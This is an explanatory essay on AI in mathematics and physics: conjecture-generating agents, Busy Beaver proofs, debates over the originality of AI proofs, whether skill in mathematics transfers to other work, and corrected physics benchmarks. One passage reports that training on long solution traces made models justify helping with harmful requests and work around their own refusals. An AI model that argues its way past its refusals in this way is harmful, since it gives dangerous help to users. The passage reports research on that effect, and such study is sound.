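*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that starts from published papers or a broad open problem. Agents called explorers propose a conjecture with partial arguments for or against it, and they must list what each argument assumes, what it establishes and what is still missing. In one example, an argument shows that two versions of an optimisation algorithm take nearly the same step if they measure curvature in similar ways. The argument works only within a certain region, and a proof that both steps stay inside it is still missing. Other agents, called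 critics, judge research value by finding the closest known result, removing whatever follows routinely from it and checking whether anything substantial remains.

Long and colleagues first tested whether MECA could arrive at the main results of 20 papers published after 2023. For each result, they gave it seven earlier papers with identifying details removed. An evaluator scored its best conjecture out of 100 for how closely it matched the published result. MECA averaged 69.0, while a simpler system that repeatedly drafted and revised its conjectures averaged 48.0. The gap suggests that developing arguments alongside a conjecture helps. MECA's score on its own is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the seven papers knowing the published result. The underlying model may also have been trained on the 20 papers, unless its training data ended before they appeared.

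In the second test, MECA wrote 100 new conjectures and a separate AI prover spent up to five hours on each.

| Outcome | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Proved | 35 |
| Refuted | 11 |
| Unresolved because the proof was too difficult | 44 |
| Unresolved because an assumption was missing | 6 |
| Unresolved because there was no clear way to start | 2 |
| Unresolved because the statement was ambiguous | 2 |

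By this count, 90 of the 100 conjectures were properly formulated, which is impressive for a machine. But the 35 that an AI could prove in an afternoon may not have been very deep, and an unresolved conjecture may be hard but uninteresting. MECA also worked within existing theories, using objects that its sources had already defined.

A Google DeepMind project went further from the literature. In *At the Limits of Computability*, dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used the Busy Beaver problem. The problem is to find how long a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, can run on a blank tape and still eventually stop, given its number of internal states. Volunteers working without AI found that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the list DeepMind used still had 1,094 machines, and nobody knew whether they ever stop.

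The DeepMind system runs each machine for five million steps and looks for repeating patterns on the tape. A language model then writes a short program to predict how a pattern changes, and tests the program on tapes it chooses. If the program makes no mistakes, AI agents try to prove the rule, first in ordinary language and then in Lean.

The paper illustrates this with Antihydra, a machine that people had already analysed. Its tape can be described by two numbers, a and b. When b is even, a rises by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2. When b is odd, a falls by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2, but if a is already 0 the machine stops. Starting from (0, 4), it goes to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). When the study appeared, nobody knew whether the machine ever stops. The stopping case might not come up in billions of steps, so a rule based only on watching the machine run would miss it. The model can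 find that case by setting up a tape with a = 0 and b = 9.

The search found 52 candidates among 1,163 machines, and the system proved rules for 26 of them. Volunteers had already worked on 15 of those, and the other 11 were new. Each of the 11 turns a question about a machine into a precise question about numbers that no one had asked before. But people chose the subject and the kind of rule to look for, and the system did not judge whether the questions mattered. The closest it came was in a second stage, which produced most of the new rules and gave a newer model more points for more compressed rules. Dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "not entirely open-ended" and that the questions may have no wider significance.

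### How original the 2026 proofs are

Even if people pose the problems, an AI might invent new ideas while solving them. Experts who recognised their own work in the proofs are best placed to judge whether this happened, and their accounts are mixed.

Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who sent reactions to Proofs and Prompts, called OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He wrote that the problems "could not be farther apart". In October he found that the solutions used a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with a related object made of layers. He had borrowed the trick from another field and recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. The solutions also used that paper and one by Hannah Alpert that extended it.

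Sauer's account shows that the model used existing tools where their inventor had not thought to use them. This is less than inventing a tool, but most mathematicians work the same way. Sauer begins with the common saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. If new uses of old tricks didn't count as original, much of human mathematics wouldn't be original.

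Henry Yuen was less enthusiastic about one of the August results. In 2016 he showed that when players share quantum entanglement, their chance of winning n copies of a game at once falls at least polynomially, roughly like 1/n or some power of it. He left open whether it falls exponentially, like 1/2ⁿ, which for 20 copies is about one in a million, compared with one in 20 for 1/n. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof begins where his paper ended and gets further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew. He found OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

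The proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip at each edge got the warmest reception. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had unpacked the argument within two weeks, and one called its implications "staggering". That comment concerns the importance of the result rather than the novelty of its ideas. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the proof draws on techniques that mathematicians, including the university's own Alexander Dunn, had already developed. The university has a reason to stress its share, but Sauer and Yuen describe the same pattern.

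None of these accounts describes an AI inventing a concept that mathematicians have begun to use. Such a concept would be hard to spot so soon, because even an expert may see an unfamiliar definition in a machine's proof as clutter until someone needs it elsewhere.

### Understanding as the product of mathematics

Many mathematicians object that even a perfect supply of proofs would not fulfill the purpose of their work. Bessis opens his essay with a line from Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He distinguishes "official math", the formal system of axioms and theorems, from "secret math", the intuition people use to expand it. In his view, the profession rewards official math with jobs and prizes but gives almost nothing for good definitions. AI can therefore break the reward system while leaving much of the real work undone.

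In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding and that theorems are a by-product. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians published in June, values proofs for giving both certainty and understanding. A computer check of 17 million lines of Lean code provides certainty but not understanding.

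The objection reached a wider public on 11 September, when Tao (2026) announced that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed an open letter. The letter was titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Hairer, 2026, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*). *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes its main points. The signatories complained that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. They also argued that an AI's ideas would never come fully alive unless mathematicians developed them and made them part of the subject.

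The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which mathematicians founded the same month, goes further. Its members promise not to work with AI companies or publish AI-generated text. Its *Members* page listed 808 people in October, of whom 532 had also given up AI in their own research. The association argues that people become experts by writing and thinking carefully, so automating that work would erode understanding in the field.

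There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. The first is about the purpose of mathematics. If that purpose is human understanding, a machine proof that nobody understands achieves little, however good the machine is. But an engineer who needs a correct algorithm can reasonably have a different purpose, and the claim about transforming science doesn't depend on mathematicians enjoying the results. The second claim is that theorems without understanding don't lead to further theorems, because those come from concepts. Bessis's own career supports this, since the famous proof came out of the definition.

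Henry Wilton raised a practical worry in response to the October release. He describes open problems as a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives mathematics structure and long-term goals. Some of a problem's value lies in the theory people create while stuck on it. For example, nineteenth-century attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem helped produce much of modern algebraic number theory. If an AI settles a problem in a few hours, mathematicians have one less reason to build the theory around it.

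### Extracting concepts from finished proofs

People might still recover some of that theory by looking for new ideas in machine proofs afterwards, as the experts did with the zeta function. The open letter partly accepts this, since one of its complaints is that the companies leave too little time for this work.

Software can also look for new concepts. Programs such as Stitch search a collection of computer programs for recurring pieces and name each one, using the kind of accounting behind the 930-line saving described above. The same method could work on a library of formal proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that the search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection but exponentially with the size of the concept. Small concepts would therefore be quick to find, while large ones would have to be built in layers from smaller ones.

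This works best when there are many related proofs to compare. By this measure, there is no benefit in naming an idea that appears in only one proof, and Bessis's definitions would have scored badly when he first wrote them down. Some proofs may also contain no concept worth extracting. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. The proof was correct, but mathematicians searched for decades without finding a short argument that explained why four colours are enough.

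The supply of experts is another limit. Wilton expects checking and digesting the October proofs in his own area to take months, and he found that the quality of the writing varied wildly. If AI companies release proofs faster than people can study them, other AIs will have to do most of the work of extracting the ideas. Those AIs would need the judgement about which ideas matter that the first AI lacked.

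### Concepts as a sign of general intelligence

Some people who doubt that AGI is near say they would be much more impressed by an original concept than by another proof. A proof can come from a long search through known methods, and training can reward it automatically. The value of a new concept depends on uses that don't exist yet, so it can't be scored automatically. An AI that regularly came up with good concepts would seem to have a kind of judgement useful in almost any field.

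AM counts against this view because it came up with prime numbers in the 1970s using a few hundred handwritten rules and was nowhere near general intelligence. Barkeshli and colleagues say that several recent systems that began with very little mathematics also found significant concepts. Inventing a concept is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence if the field is narrow, or if the program's designers built in a language that makes the right idea easy to find. It would be much stronger evidence if an AI invented concepts across many fields and mathematicians then chose to use them.

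Proofs also matter more than the sceptics allow. General intelligence depends partly on range, and OpenAI's October results cover most areas of mathematics, while the Busy Beaver system does only one thing. Proving and inventing also overlap somewhat, since a long enough proof may be impossible to find without a new definition.

A better test would ensure that the model wasn't recalling existing work. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a model only on mathematics from before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people did next. For instance, researchers could see whether a model trained only on work written by 1940 arrives at category theory, a general language for comparing mathematical structures that dates from 1945. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest tracking how often later papers use a concept that an AI has proposed. This could take years. Bessis posted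 his definitions in 2006, and the 700-page book that filled in much of the missing groundwork came out nine years later.

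## Whether skill in mathematics carries over to other work

An AI that was good only at mathematics would be of limited use to a hospital or a factory. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, written in spring 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked how far the skill might spread. In which fields besides mathematics and coding can a computer automatically grade answers to hard problems? And how much does training on automatically graded tasks improve a model's work on other tasks?

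Developers can train models directly in more fields if automatic grading extends to them. If skill in mathematics and code carries over to other work, developers can keep training on those two subjects, and the models will also improve at much of the other work without direct training in it.

Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. For example, someone has to run a reaction to find out whether it produces a certain chemical. A poem that must fit fixed constraints has no single right answer, but a program can often check instantly whether it meets them. Developers also use AI models as graders. A model can grade almost anything, but nobody can guarantee that it will reward what people want.

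She guessed that developers would find ways to automate grading in a few more fields. Models trained on those fields would then need only perhaps hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples to become excellent in each of many others.

OpenAI's researchers hope that habits learned from mathematics will generalise to ungraded tasks. Academics have tested this kind of transfer directly by training small models only on mathematics, then testing them on other subjects.

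### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 publicly downloadable models that do well at mathematics. In most of them, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The models differed in too many ways to show why, so the researchers also trained their own.

The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion adjustable internal numbers, and some 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate worked solutions word by word. A larger model had written these solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. They then gave both copies 12 tests, four in each of three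 groups.

| Average score (%) | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, common sense, following instructions, spotting false statements) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

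Both methods roughly doubled the mathematics score and raised the average for other reasoning. They differed most in the bottom row, where copying cut the score by more than half and reinforcement learning raised it.

Huan and colleagues summarise this with a transferability index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the starting score. They average these relative gains within each group of tests, then divide the group's average by the average for mathematics and multiply by 100. An index of 100 means scores on the other tasks rose by the same proportion as scores in mathematics, and a negative index means they fell.

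For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the non-reasoning tests work out like this:

- Conversation rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%.
- Common sense about time rose from 67.7 to 74.0, a gain of 9%.
- Following instructions rose from 69.2 to 70.0, a gain of 1%.
- Spotting false statements rose from 35.7 to 40.7, a gain of 14%.

The average gain is 51.6%. The gains on the four mathematics tests were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 175.9%. The index is therefore 100 × 51.6/175.9, or 29.3. For the model that copied solutions, the index is −41.2.

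Most of the index of 29.3 comes from the conversation test, on which the untrained model did so badly that a modest rise counts as 182%. Without that test the index would be less than 5, so it does not show that nearly a third of the improvement carried over. The losses from copying may also overstate how much knowledge the model lost. The copying model scored 2.3% at spotting false statements, a yes-or-no test on which guessing should get about half right, so it probably often failed to answer in the expected form. That is a real fault, but easier to fix than lost knowledge.

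### Why learning from its own attempts may preserve a model's other skills

A model trained to copy a solution learns to predict each next word. The standard training rule raises the model's score for the correct word by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. This value is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the second increase is almost ten times as large.

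Training a model to copy another model's solutions requires many strong corrections to its parameters, because those solutions contain many words it would hardly ever have chosen. The same parameters also produce the model's emails and conversation, so the corrections can disturb those too. A model that learns from its own attempts seldom encounters such words, since it writes a word with a 1% chance of being chosen only about once in a hundred tries. Learning this way mostly makes the model choose more reliably among things it could already do.

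Huan and colleagues found evidence of this in the models' word choices. They asked each model to write a resignation email to a boss. The untrained model would have ranked only 14 of the words in the reinforcement-trained model's email differently, compared with 158 in the copying model's. Those 158 included many uses of "wait" and "alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but out of place in a resignation email.

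The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, attributes the carryover more precisely to on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it wrote itself. Skill also carries over with supervised training if the model learns from its own text, so the reward is not essential.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that skill learned by copying solutions carries over poorly. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20,480 problems and the same base model. After one pass through the solutions, they too found weak transfer. After eight passes, however, scores on other subjects had recovered from an early dip and risen above their starting level. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3% and following instructions from 64.2%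 to 68.9%. In a rough comparison with reinforcement learning on the same problems, copying did better on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods did not use equal amounts of computing.

The team also trained the model on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. The solutions contained no science, but the model's science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. They showed a solver trying something, checking it and backing up after a mistake, and those habits seem to be what carried over. This is good evidence for OpenAI's hope, at least on exam questions.

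The same persistence also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests after they learned from long solutions. Justifications for helping, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of their responses, compared with 6.3% before training. When Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory reasoning and kept only the final write-ups, the figure was 31.0%. They suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles, including its own reasons for refusing.

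### Gains that stop at law and medicine

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee broad transfer either. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 existing reinforcement-trained models with the same models before that training. The 16 tests covered mathematics, coding and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average the models improved in the fields they had trained on and got worse in the others.

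They then trained a separate copy of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems from each of the three fields. For mathematics, they also tried a second training algorithm and a different starting model.

| Change in score (percentage points) | Fields in the training | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 18 existing models, average | +2.9 | −3.2 |
| 1.5-billion model, trained on mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 |
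| Same model, second algorithm | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on mathematics | +6.5 | +1.4 |

The last row is an exception that the researchers play down. The gain of 1.4 points is small but statistically significant, so training on mathematics alone did help that model outside mathematics. The 18 existing models also varied widely around their average, from a loss of 28 points outside the trained fields to a gain of 24.

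Training on mathematics improved coding, and among the existing models, training on code improved mathematics. Existing models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 in law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues think the results differ because a proof and a program both proceed by fixed logical steps, while a lawyer has to find the relevant clause in a long document and weigh conflicting statements.

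The results of Huan and colleagues fit this pattern better than their averages suggest. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised their model's coding score by 11 points and its science score by 15, but its medical exam score by only 2.6. Training a small model on proofs would therefore probably do little to help a health ministry analyze patchy hospital records.

Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it was trained on. Hu and colleagues infer that messy reasoning includes the skills needed for tidy reasoning. Alternatively, the training on messy questions may not have worked well, and almost any practice might have brought out mathematical ability the model already had.

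### From small models to the largest

These experiments show that transfer depends heavily on how developers train a model, but they can't show how much skill would transfer in a system like GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used models that were mostly much smaller than the leading systems, and trained them on one subject for a short time. Large companies train models on many subjects at once. If a model gets worse in one field, they can correct this by adding training in that field, and outsiders testing the finished model would then never see the damage.

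The two groups that studied model size disagree about its effect. Ren and colleagues trained four models to imitate the same examples. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved across many fields, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse. If that trend continued, the leading systems would transfer skill very well. But Hu and colleagues found that in larger models the gains from reinforcement learning grew faster inside the trained fields than outside them. The two groups used different training methods, so both results could be right.

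Developers can also aim for transfer. The method in *Transferability for General Reasoning* chooses what a model should practise next partly by estimating how much each field helps the others. Across six kinds of reasoning, it raised the average score of two small models by up to 3.7 points, compared with choosing only by how much the model could still learn in each field. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) describes a way to stop reinforcement learning from eroding a model's general abilities, by mixing in practice on those abilities and giving more weight to whichever are declining. Both methods use training outside mathematics, so they support Toner's guess about small additional training sets more than the idea that training on proofs alone would be enough.

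### Theoretical physics

Mathematical skill is most likely to carry over to theoretical physics, where much of the daily work is calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day without AI. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33.

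One problem is to calculate the Page time, roughly the moment when information starts to come back out, for an object like a black hole stretched into a string. Physicists had published a similar calculation for five dimensions, but this problem is set in four. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically while avoiding errors near points where they become infinite. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two weaker models, from Google and the Chinese company Z.ai, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

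Astra first appeared to have solved a little under 90% of the set. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that when the researchers showed Astra the human answers and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own solutions and corrected them. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty answers, now has Astra examine one of his old papers a day, and it comments on nearly every one.

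The problems are difficult, but they are not the hardest part of physics. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. They told contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it to the test. They can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers. They ran the full test only once per system, so a score could easily have been a problem or two higher or lower.

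The same model does far worse on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of them on average. Four AI models judged the answers without a reference solution, so the figure is less reliable than a score based on known answers. Still, the gap is far too large for judging errors alone to explain. It resembles the gap in mathematics between results on First Proof, where the answers existed but were unpublished, and results on OpenAI's open problems.

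### Correcting the physics exams

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models' poor results on the best-known physics tests were largely due to faults in the tests. Until autumn 2026, those results had made it reasonable to think that the models were much weaker in physics than in mathematics. The team had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six tests. In 194 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 were the model's own mistakes.

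Some of the grading errors were trivial. The model GPT-5.6-Sol had to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth on top. It answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grading program gave the model's answer a score of zero.

After the physicists had repaired or removed faulty questions and regraded the rest, GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose steeply:

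| Test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt (research-style problems) | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The two columns cover somewhat different questions. On CritPt, for example, the physicists reviewed 56 of 70 problems and kept 54. But removing hard questions explains little of that rise. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems with their original wording when the team graded it against answers the physicists had worked out themselves.

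The mistakes that remained after the audit often came from carelessness about what the question asked or when a rule applied. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight. The model used a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to work out where they land, without noticing that the fragments could land at different times. Another question excluded one wavelength of light, but the model used it in all four attempts. Mathematics should be good training against such mistakes, since overlooking a condition makes a proof fail.

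Ansari and colleagues also gave open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress and did not fully solve any. The researchers tried only "several" problems, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the skill behind the new proofs doesn't fully carry over even to the science closest to mathematics. Open questions in physics are often less sharply defined than those in mathematics, and an answer may need an experiment to confirm it.

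### The nine-loop calculation

Another success in physics came from a public challenge. Physicists calculate how particles scatter by adding ever finer corrections, which they count in "loops", and each extra loop usually makes the calculation much harder. At a June 2026 conference in honour of the physicist Lance Dixon, Anastasia Volovich proposed a nine-loop calculation as the benchmark for any "AI takeover". Matt von Hippel, who writes the physics blog 4gravitons, turned the idea into a challenge, and in September Anthropic published his account of how Claude had met it. Chandra and colleagues cite this as an example of an AI agent solving a well-defined problem on its own.

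Von Hippel doubts that the AI could have done it six months earlier. He warns against assuming that progress will stop here, writing, "If you think there's a limit, you need to argue for it." His warning also applies to *TheoPhysEval*. In a September talk, one of its organisers said that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, Astra could solve almost all of them.

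The challenge also shows what physicists still contribute, since Volovich knew that nine loops would be a meaningful target. According to Chandra and colleagues, someone has to construct a theory and ask the right questions about it before any calculation like this. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers say they have not measured this and that others may have had different experiences.

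### Transfer or direct training

None of these physics results shows that practising mathematics made the models good at physics. Companies don't publish full details of their training, and every problem in *TheoPhysEval* has an answer that a program can check, so developers could have rewarded their models directly for solving physics problems. If they did, the results show that training with automatic grading has spread to physics, but not that skill carries over from graded tasks to ungraded ones.

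A third, less interesting explanation is that the models have read a great deal of physics. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, even though many depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. A model that knows the formulas and can do the algebra needs little else to solve a routine problem.

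Toner had the same difficulty with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports. It seemed to show that reasoning skill could carry over beyond mathematics and code, but OpenAI had also trained it on browsing tasks, and she couldn't tell how much that training had contributed.

A company could find out whether training in mathematics improves other skills by training a large model with and without it, but that would be expensive, and the company would have little reason to publish the result. The answer matters more for forecasting AI progress than for using AI. If skill in a field comes mainly from direct training in that field, AI will improve more slowly where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment or a court case. Mathematical methods could still spread between fields, as when biologists borrow them from physics.

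### Where the strongest models still slip

Strong models are not fully reliable even on questions they can answer. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol got 91.4% right at least once in four tries, but a single try was right only 78.7% of the time. In mathematics that difference may not matter, because a program can check all four proofs and keep one that works. Where no program can grade the answers, the single-try rate is more useful, because someone who asks four times may get conflicting replies and have no easy way to choose between them.

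Some of the models' mistakes in *TheoPhysEval* were failures of judgement more than of calculation. Chandra and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, when it could search the web, took its starting data for one problem from a published paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make that mistake without web access. Astra, working without the web, dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.

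Ansari and colleagues used only text questions, so their scores don't measure how well a model reads graphs or photographs, which many scientists do every day. A model that misreads a graph can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer, and practice on written proofs would probably do little to prevent the misreading.

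## How AI builds mathematical models of nature

A program can measure how closely a mathematical model fits the data, but it cannot prove that the model is true. Since the 1970s, researchers have used this measure of fit to search for models automatically.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer adjusts its constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form too. Many programs do this by imitating evolution:

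1. Generate a few hundred short formulas at random from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and powers.
2. Adjust the constants in each formula until it fits the data as closely as it can.
3. Score each formula by adding its error to a penalty for its length. Lower scores are better.
4. Discard the worst formulas and make altered copies of the best, for example by changing a power or swapping parts between two formulas.
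5. Repeat from step 2 until the best score stops improving.

For example, Johannes Kepler knew of six planets and spent years looking for a rule that connects a planet's distance from the Sun (a) with the time it takes to orbit (T).

| Planet | Distance (Earth = 1) | Period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 |
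| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 |

Suppose the error is the average percentage by which a formula misses the six periods, and each symbol in the formula adds one point. The formula 0.851a has three symbols: the constant, the multiplication and the variable. Here are five formulas the search might try and their predictions for Uranus, which nobody had identified as a planet in Kepler's time.

| Formula for T | Average error | Symbols | Score | Period of Uranus (actual: 84.0 years) |
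|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.851a | 36.3% | 3 | 39.3 | 16.3 years |
| 0.438a² | 45.5% | 5 | 50.5 | 161 years |
| 0.319a² + 0.620a | 9.1% | 9 | 18.1 | 129 years |
| a^1.5 | 0.04% | 3 | 3.04 | 84.1 years |
| Sum of powers up to a⁵, with six constants | 0% | 29 | 29 | about −600 years |

The first formula makes Mercury's year 37% too long and Saturn's 72% too short. The second makes Mercury's year too short and Saturn's too long, so a power between 1 and 2 is worth trying. A power of 1.5 almost eliminates the error. This is Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619.

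The last row shows why the length penalty matters. A formula with six constants can pass through six points exactly, so a search that only minimised error would choose it over Kepler's law. But that formula predicts an impossible orbital period for Uranus, about −600 years.

Miles Cranmer, a Cambridge researcher who wrote PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, describes the same advantage in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*. He says short equations are easier to interpret than a neural network's predictions and tend to hold up better on data unlike the original set. But finding them takes an enormous amount of computing. With eight possible symbols, there are only 512 strings of length three, but about 10¹⁸ of length 20. Most of those strings aren't valid formulas, but a program still couldn't try all the ones that are.

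A formula can fit the data perfectly without explaining it. The 1.5-power relation between orbital period and distance also fits Jupiter's moons, but each moon takes about 32 times as long to orbit as a planet would at the same distance from the Sun. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explains the difference by mass, since Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's. No search through the table of planets could have found the effect of mass, because all six planets orbit the same Sun.

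### Language models that search for equations

The best-known early success with modern methods was AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark released in 2020. It looked for properties such as symmetry that let it split a hard problem into easier ones. It recovered all 100 equations in a set taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the previous leading program recovered 71. However, Udrescu and Tegmark had generated the data from those equations, so the program always had the right variables.

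More recent systems use a language model to propose formulas and an ordinary optimiser to fit the constants. This can greatly shorten the search. A model trained on text about epidemics will probably try multiplying the susceptible fraction by the infected fraction early on, while a random search might take hours to find that product. But the model may also reproduce a formula from its training text instead of deriving it from the data.

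Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues designed *LLM-SRBench* (2025) to make it harder for models to recite memorized formulas. Its 239 problems include familiar equations rearranged into unfamiliar forms and invented equations with plausible extra terms. The best system they tested found the right formula 31.5% of the time. In *NewtonBench* (2025), Zheng and colleagues altered well-known laws of physics and let AI agents run simulated experiments to find the new versions. The agents did fairly well on simple systems but much worse with even a little measurement noise. Access to a programming tool sometimes made the stronger models worse, because they settled too soon on a formula that fitted reasonably well.

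Both tests used language models released in 2025 or earlier, so today's best models would probably score higher. The weakness with noisy data still matters because real measurements are always noisy, and hospital records are much noisier than measurements of planetary orbits.

### Constraining, building and interpreting a model

Many scientific models are too complicated to write as a one-line formula. A biologist's model of a nerve cell, for example, may be a program with dozens of adjustable numbers that simulates the cell's voltage. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026) sets out a three-step plan for such cases: constrain a model with data, build new models, and interpret them. Anthropic published the article and supports the three researchers with a grant.

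Jakob Macke's research group helped develop simulation-based inference, one of the main methods for the first step. For the epidemic model, researchers would first run the equations with thousands of different pairs of values for β, the infection rate, and γ, the recovery rate. They would then train a neural network on the results to estimate which pairs could have produced a given curve of cases. Given the real case counts, the network would return a range of plausible values instead of a single best guess, so researchers could also see how uncertain the estimates are.

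A version from Macke's group saves computing by working in rounds. After each round, it drops the values that look implausible and simulates only the rest. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (Guillot, 2026) applied this version to neutron stars, the collapsed remains of large stars. As a neutron star spins, hot spots on its surface produce pulses of X-rays, and the shape of the pulses depends on the star's mass and radius. The method gave results consistent with the standard one while using between 1/242 and 1/33 as much computing. At that rate, a week-long calculation would take between 42 minutes and about five hours.

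Guillot used simulated data, for which the right answers were known. Real data are a harder test because the simulator may leave out a physical effect. A network trained only on simulated stars would not have learned that effect and may return the wrong radius with high confidence.

An AI building a model has to choose the model's parts as well as their settings. Macke and Cornelius Schröder had already published a method for this in 2024, in *Simultaneous identification of models and parameters of scientific simulators*. People list the parts a model might contain, and a neural network estimates which combinations of parts and settings could have produced the data. In an epidemic model, the optional parts might include fading immunity and a delay before infected people become infectious. Ten optional parts allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models. Like the formula search, though, the method can only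 combine what is on the list, so all 1,024 models will be wrong if the virus spreads through the water supply and nobody listed that route.

Interpretation matters most when the model is a neural network, whose millions of internal numbers mean nothing to a scientist. Cranmer uses symbolic regression to interpret these networks. Researchers train a network to make predictions, then search for a short formula that reproduces what it does. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of observed motions of the Sun, planets and large moons, then recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. But they had designed the network to assume that bodies act on each other in pairs with equal and opposite forces, so Newton's laws of motion were already built in.

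### When an accurate model misses the law

Without such assumptions, a network may predict orbits very well yet contain nothing like Newton's law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on simulated solar systems whose planets obeyed Newton's law exactly. It learned to predict each planet's next position very well. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet.

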